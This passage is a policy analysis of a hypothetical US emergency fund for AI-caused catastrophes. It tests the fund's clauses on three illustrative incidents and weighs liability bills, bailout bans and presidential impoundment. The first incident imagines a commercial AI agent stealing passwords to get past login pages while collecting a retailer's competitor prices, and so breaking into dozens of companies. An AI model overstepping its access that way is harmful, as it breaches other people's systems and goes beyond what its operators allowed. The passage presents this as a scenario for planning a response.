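To pursue the company, the fund would need a strong legal claim. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make the developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would have to show that a model caused the harm, but not that the developer had been careless or the model defective. The rule would apply to incidents that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. If several developers had built on one another's work, a victim could recover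 the whole sum from any of them.

The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers, and it would cover foreseeable harm from open-weight models for five years after release. These rules would make it easier for a fund to get its money back from a solvent company. But if the company had $20 billion and the damage was $50 billion, the fund would be $30 billion short.

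## A model fund tested on three incidents

The model fund in this section is an illustration that nobody has proposed, and its sums and deadlines are made up. Its director can send help within hours and can switch remedies without a new law if the first diagnosis is wrong. This design works fairly well for a break-in and for a wave of hospital failures. It works less well when a company that public services rely on runs out of money, because the ban on rescues then hurts the public too and officials can look for the money elsewhere. The strongest objection to the fund comes from the budget disputes of 2025 and 2026, in which the president refused to spend money that Congress had approved.

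### The clauses

| Clause | Rule | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit and repair serious harm when an AI system is, or may be, a cause. Safety comes first, then essential services, then property | Congress did not rank TARP's aims; the diagnosis of the Hugging Face break-in changed within five days |
| Listed uses | Outside responders, computing, software repair, medical supplies, substitute staff and systems for essential services, repayable advances to institutions that serve the public | The cyber fund's list of uses; Medicare's advances after the Change Healthcare attack |
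| Catch-all use | Anything else the purpose requires, once the director publishes a written reason. The inspector can hold the payment for up to 48 hours | TARP's catch-all clause, which required a written determination but no reasons |
| Declaration | The director alone opens the first instalment. The secretary of Homeland Security opens the second, and must answer the director's request in writing within 48 hours | The cyber fund, which very probably no secretary had opened by September 2025 |
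| First instalment | $100 million for each incident, at once | WHO's small early payments |
| Second instalment | $5 billion, of which officials can commit $1 billion before Congress votes. Whatever they have not committed lapses after 30 days unless both chambers approve | TARP's second half, which Congress could stop only by voting against it |
| Inspector | In post before any incident, with several years' budget in hand | TARP's inspector general, who took office after the Treasury had paid out $198 billion |
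| Ban on rescues | No buying shares in AI developers, lending to them or guaranteeing their debts | TARP's loans to the carmakers |
| End date | No new commitments after five years, though signed contracts continue | TARP's two-year limit; the cyber fund's expiry in 2028 |

The first instalment is roughly the annual cost of a government centre that would test frontier models and advise the president in emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that cost at $67 million to $155 million and suggests authorising the centre for five years, with a GAO review after three.

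Supporters have to win a vote to release the second instalment, whereas in January 2009 opponents of the TARP's second instalment had to win one to stop it. Both chambers must hold the vote, and a simple majority is enough, so a minority of senators can't block the money with a filibuster.

The director also has to publish standard contracts and prices before any incident. Congress let the Treasury publish its methods for buying and pricing assets up to two business days after its first purchase, which was too late to influence that purchase. Each standard contract lets the director cancel work that proves useless. The cyber fund's law in the U.S. Code forbids the secretary to name an affected company in a published declaration, and the model fund copies this rule because victims might otherwise keep quiet.

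### An AI agent breaks into other companies

Early on a Saturday, a payroll company finds an intruder in its servers and calls CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

| Time since the call | What investigators learn | What the director does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Two more companies report the same intruder, which works too fast to be a person | Opens the first instalment and calls in responders under standby contracts |
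| 9 hours | They suspect criminals running an open-weight model | Pays the responders a first $500,000 and hires a firm to trace the gang's servers for $3 million |
| 2 days | The intruder has reached 60 companies | Commits $9 million to repairs, at $150,000 for each company |
| 3 days | The logs lead to a commercial AI agent. A retailer had told it to collect rivals' prices, and it was stealing passwords to get past login pages | Cancels the tracing contract after spending $2 million of the $3 million |
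| 3 days and 4 hours | The agent's developer cuts it off and hands over its records | Pays responders to warn 200 more companies named in the records |

The director can change course without anyone's agreement, because the tracing, the repairs and the warnings are all listed uses. The false start costs $2 million and delays the response by almost three days, during which the agent keeps running.

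The three days matter more than the money. The director might save most of them by calling every large developer in the first hour, and should probably do that before hiring anyone.

If the developer had refused to help, the fund could not have compelled it. The Lieu–Moran bill would give the secretary of Homeland Security that power, but it is not yet law.

It is harder to decide who should pay in the end. The cyber fund can help on a "reimbursable or non-reimbursable basis", and the model fund would do the same, so the director could help the payroll company on Saturday and bill someone later. But if an agent steals passwords, the retailer will blame the developer for the agent and the developer will blame the retailer for its instructions, and taxpayers would cover the bill in the meantime.

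### Software flaws shut down hospitals

At 4 a.m. on a Monday, 40 hospitals lose their medication records, and by evening the number has risen to 300. The director releases the first instalment after six hours and sends engineers and temporary pharmacists, although nobody yet knows whether AI is involved.

After 20 hours, the company that makes the records software finds a flaw and issues a fix. The diagnosis is that criminals are exploiting this flaw. The secretary declares an incident ten hours later, and the director commits $300 million to install the fix at 1,500 hospitals, or $200,000 per hospital.

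On the fifth day, hospitals that have installed the fix start to fail again. The attackers had used an AI model to find a dozen flaws in a piece of free software used in many medical products, and the fix closed only one of them. By then, installers have visited 600 hospitals at a cost of $120 million. The director cancels the remaining $180 million. The work already paid for closed a real flaw, but it has not reopened the hospitals.

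The new remedy is to run 1,000 hospitals on paper while engineers replace the shared software. Extra staff cost $400,000 a week at each hospital, or $400 million a week in all. This is a listed use, and the secretary's declaration covers the incident and not a particular remedy, so the director again needs nobody's permission. The limit is the money available before a vote:

$1 billion − $120 million = $880 million, or about 15 days of extra staff

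The money therefore runs out around day 20, well before the 30-day deadline for Congress. Members would vote after the remedy had changed and, unlike House Republicans in October 2008, would know what they were paying for.

Members of Congress might not be in Washington, however. In late September 2026 the House was out of session until after the November election (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). If hospitals had failed that week, House leaders would have had to call members back from their campaigns or let the second instalment lapse. A longer deadline would avoid this but give officials more time to spend without consent.

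The director needs the catch-all clause on day 7. Engineers want to repair an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein, but its maker stopped selling it years ago and still owns the code. The list covers repairing software but doesn't clearly cover buying it. The director wants to buy the code for $15 million and must publish a reason, which would reveal to the attackers which pump to target. The cyber fund has a similar problem, and its law requires the secretary to send Congress an unclassified notice that marks any information exempt from public disclosure. The director could likewise publish the price and general purpose, and give the pump's name only to the inspector and the committees.

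The inspector reads the contract and lets it through after six hours, though she could have held it for 48. A hold that long might be sensible for a $15 million purchase in a slow week, but very dangerous while pumps are failing. Without any hold, she could only describe payments that had already gone out, as TARP's watchdogs did.

The words "may be" in the purpose clause are also a problem. Without them, the fund could not have acted on the first morning, because the director could not have proved that AI was a cause. But attackers now routinely use AI models, so one "may be" a cause of almost any serious cyberattack. Legislators would have to either accept that they had created a general cyber fund or require proof of AI's role, which would keep the fund from acting in the first days.

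### A developer fails while public services need its models

In the third incident, a leading developer's agents have corrupted payment records at several banks, and the secretary has already declared an incident. The developer's models also process benefit claims in 12 states and prescriptions at 300 hospitals. On day 1, the developer's lenders refuse to renew their loans. Its chief financial officer tells officials that the company has $20 billion in assets and owes $14 billion, so it is solvent but short of cash. It needs $3 billion for 60 days.

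Taken at face value, this is the kind of case in which central banks lend, but the fund is banned from lending. By the next morning, governors are calling, and a lawyer in the department suggests that the fund buy a year of the developer's services on behalf of the states and hospitals, and pay the $3 billion now. The lawyer's reasoning is that substitute systems for essential services are a listed use of the fund.

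The inspector objects that paying a company a year in advance when it is short of cash is in effect a loan. If the company collapsed after three weeks, the government would be owed 49 weeks of service and would have to claim for them alongside the other creditors. But the department has called the payment a listed use, and she can hold only catch-all payments. The lawyer's argument is at least as good as the one used to treat GM as a financial institution, and a court would probably not rule on it until the money had been paid out. The ban therefore needs another sentence, allowing the fund to pay a developer only for services it has already delivered.

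Suppose the director refuses to pay in advance. On day 6 the banks file claims of $15 billion. The company now owes $29 billion and has assets of $20 billion, which are worth much less once its customers start leaving. The first diagnosis was wrong, and most of the $3 billion would have gone to lenders who had made a bad bet.

The company files for bankruptcy on day 8. Bankrupt companies can usually keep operating if someone lends them cash on the condition of being repaid first. The US government made such loans to GM and Chrysler in 2009. The fund can't make them, and private lenders are wary of the banks' claims, so the models go offline.

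Running only the models that the states and hospitals use would cost $30 million a week. The director offers to pay that each week for the service delivered the week before. The bankruptcy judge has to approve the deal, the owner of the data centre has to keep the power on, and enough engineers have to stay. Getting all of them to agree takes five days. Moving the public services to other developers' models takes ten weeks and costs another $150 million, so the total is:

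10 × $30 million + $150 million = $450 million

This fits within the $1 billion that needs no vote. The states and hospitals lose their systems for five days, during which benefits arrive late and pharmacists check prescriptions by hand. The developer may also lose its safety staff, and a bankrupt company is poorly placed to protect model weights that a foreign government wants to steal. The director could hire guards for the weights under the catch-all clause, because hiring guards is neither a loan nor a purchase of shares.

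The ban would have looked worse if the chief financial officer had been right. A sound company would have gone bankrupt because it couldn't get a 60-day loan, and the public would have lost its services. But officials can't reliably tell a sound company from an unsound one in the first week, as they couldn't with the banks in September 2008, and the prospect of a loan would create moral hazard. The ban avoids these risks but allows some unnecessary failures.

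### Whether the ban would hold

A ban in one fund's law doesn't bind the rest of the government. If a minority of senators blocked an exception, as happened with the carmakers in December 2008, the president could turn to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, as President Clinton did for Mexico in 1995.

A House resolution from Casar (2026) opposes rescuing insolvent AI firms, or financial firms exposed to them, by any route, including the Exchange Stabilization Fund, emergency loans from the Fed, capital injections and debt guarantees. It describes the 2008 rescue at length as a warning. It calls for insolvent AI firms to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for the government to support the people they harm.

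The measure is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), but it may carry more weight in the new Congress. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that 13 House Democrats backed it days before their party won the House, and that its co-lead, Maxine Waters, is expected to chair the Financial Services Committee. If legislators were frightened, Congress could repeal even a binding version in a few days.

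The resolution also opposes special assistance meant to support the "sustainment" of an insolvent firm's operations. The director's weekly payments would keep part of the bankrupt developer running. They are meant to help the hospitals, not the shareholders, but the creditors would welcome them too, and a determined opponent could call them a bailout.

The government might also own part of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about a 5 percent government stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The president had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for doing the same with AI companies. A government that holds shares in a developer has a financial reason to save it. If the company gave the government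 the shares, the model's ban on buying them would not apply.

### Three other ways to find the money

Congress could simply wait and vote after the event. These are the times from the request to the signed law in four cases:

| Request | Signed into law | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Financial rescue, 19 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 14 |
| Hurricane Sandy, 7 December 2012 | 29 January 2013 | 53 |
| First COVID-19 money, 24 February 2020 | 6 March 2020 | 11 |
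| Hurricane Helene and other disasters, 18 November 2024 | 21 December 2024 | 33 |

The count starts with the request, and requests can come late. Sandy struck on 29 October 2012, and its main relief law came 92 days later. People got help before then because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already had a standing disaster fund. Congress can act slowly after hurricanes partly because it has already funded the first weeks of relief.

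Voting on money after an incident does have advantages. Legislators know what has happened and roughly what it will cost, and a president who asks for emergency money generally means to spend it. In the case of the failing developer, Congress could also debate a rescue openly, on a bill with a named sponsor.

A narrow fund could instead pay by formula, for example $250,000 to any hospital that loses its records for more than 24 hours. In the second incident, 300 hospitals would receive a total of $75 million by the second or third day, regardless of what caused the failure or who was president. If the law made the payment an entitlement, a hospital could sue for it, which is a considerable advantage over a discretionary grant. But the payroll company would receive nothing, and a hospital that could restore its records after 23 hours would have a financial incentive to wait until the 24 hours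 had passed.

Officials could also use existing budgets. An agency can often shift money between activities within one appropriation, but it needs legal authority to move money between appropriations. The Federation of American Scientists suggests initially funding its proposed centre through such a shift or a supplemental appropriation.

For the first incident, the cyber fund would do almost everything the model fund does. The model mainly adds a director who can open the fund without a cabinet secretary, and Congress could make that change to the cyber fund's law in one paragraph. The cyber fund would be inadequate for the hospitals, because its $80 million would cover only a fifth of one week's bill for extra staff, and its law provides for "technical contract personnel", a term that doesn't fit pharmacists well.

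| | Agent break-in | Hospital failures | Failing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fund | Pays within hours | Pays within hours; needs a vote by about day 20 | Pays for services, but only after an outage |
| Vote after the event | Probably never happens | Weeks | Could allow an open rescue |
| Formula | Pays nothing | Pays a fixed sum in two or three days | Pays only once services stop |
| Existing budgets | Cyber fund covers most of it | Far too small without a new law | May allow a rescue nobody voted for |

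Transfers also take money from other uses. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, fedbudgetguy's running list of news about budget disputes, includes a complaint by House Democrats that a Pentagon agreement could make billions meant for medical research, including work on Ebola and influenza, available for other purposes. It also reports that senators asked whether $352 million moved from Secret Service personnel and training had gone towards a White House ballroom. An AI emergency is a better reason to move money than a ballroom, but officials would be using much the same power.

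### The case against any standing fund

Opponents of a standing fund can accept that it works as designed in all three incidents and still object, because the tests assume that officials want to use it properly. The executive would hold the money, possibly for years, and recent presidents' budget officials have disagreed with Congress about what to do with money it approved.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and can hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing in that time, the president must release it. But many appropriations expire on 30 September. If the president asks to cancel such money in the last days of September, it expires before the 45 days are up. Budget experts call this a pocket rescission.

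President Trump did this on 25 September 2026 with about $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The House was away, so Congress could not have voted in time. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* concluded four days later that he may not withhold money past its expiry date. The White House budget director accused GAO of partisanship, and White House officials say GAO's opinions don't bind them (Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026)).

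The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* explains GAO's view that the act implicitly requires the president to release money while agencies can still use it, because otherwise nobody could make it available as the act demands. The budget office replies that the act lets him withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel it, and does not forbid a late request. GAO's reading is more convincing, since the budget office's would let a president cancel any expiring money by waiting until late summer to ask, and Congress plainly did not pass the act to give him that power.

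Even a sound legal argument may not stop a cancellation. States, housing groups and education grantees sued, and a judge paused the cancellation of $56 million in housing grants (Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026)). But in 2025 the Supreme Court had let the administration cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid in the same way. The Court found that the administration had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act did not allow the grantees' suit, and it gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. It expressly left open whether pocket rescissions are legal. On that point, Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* goes too far in describing the courts as agreeing that the administration's actions are illegal.

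This makes the model's end date a weakness, because a president reluctant to spend the money can wait for it to lapse. The cyber fund's money lapses on 30 September 2028, so on the budget office's theory a message to Congress after the middle of August that year would be enough to cancel it. Congress could remove the end date, but then a fund that nobody had used or reviewed might last for decades.

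A flexible mandate also makes delay easier to defend. In January 2025 the Interior Department suspended payments under the 2021 infrastructure law for about a month. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*, GAO found the pause lawful, partly because the law gave the department wide discretion and the department had missed no statutory deadline. The programme had until November 2026 to run, so a month had not "meaningfully slowed" it. None of the three incidents could wait a month for help. The discretion that lets the director drop a useless software fix would also let a successor spend weeks reviewing the options.

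GAO excuses a "programmatic delay", such as a pause for environmental reviews, but not a freeze on money that Congress has ordered spent (Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Recent GAO Decisions Demonstrate the Limits of Impoundment*). The model's 48-hour deadline for the secretary would help prevent delays because missing it would break the law, though the secretary can meet it by answering no.

Congress has already tried to stop a president from choosing which emergency money to release. Its 2025 spending law made emergency money available only if the president designated all of it, but in March 2025 he designated only some. GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* concluded that none of the money was therefore legally available, and that the Justice Department, the housing department and NASA had broken the law by spending it. The decision came in November 2026, almost 20 months after the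 president's message. An emergency fund would be useless if it took that long to settle whether its money could be spent.

The opposite danger is that officials spend the money too readily. In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, the White House announced $90 payments to more than 20 million older Americans, using money set aside to improve Medicare, according to a Washington Post report that fedbudgetguy lists. In January the budget office had ordered a review of federal money going to 14 mostly Democratic-run states. A catch-all clause could let a president declare an incident at a company he disliked or send responders first to hospitals in friendly states. The inspector could hold a payment for two days and publish her objections, but she can't hold payments for the listed uses, which would cover many of these choices.

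The watchdogs are also weaker than they look. Politico reported in October that GAO had only an acting head, who was wary of suing the administration without Congress's direct approval, although the Supreme Court had suggested that only GAO might be able to sue under the 1974 act. The White House had floated the budget office's own deputy director as GAO's next head. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* warned that the agency's role might soon change. GAO also depends on yearly appropriations, and most of its staff were not permitted to work during the 2025 shutdown, according to a notice on its *Department of Homeland Security*. The model gives its inspector several years' budget for this reason, but that would not protect an inspector whom the president could dismiss.

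Supporters of a fund can reply that a president can withhold ordinary budgets too, and that refusing to create a fund wouldn't prevent this. In January 2026 the administration briefly paused a grant of about $5 billion that pays for emergency preparedness and work on disease outbreaks, among other things. But withholding emergency money is harder to notice. When officials stop a grant, the people who relied on it find out within weeks and can go to court or to the newspapers. If officials quietly decide never to open an emergency fund, nobody finds out until the hospitals fail, and by then the hospitals may have skipped their own preparations because they were counting on the fund.

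The model's first instalment alone could instead run the proposed testing centre for most of a year. The existing federal centre had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. Testers would be useful whether or not an incident occurred, and they could have telephoned the developer on that first Saturday morning.
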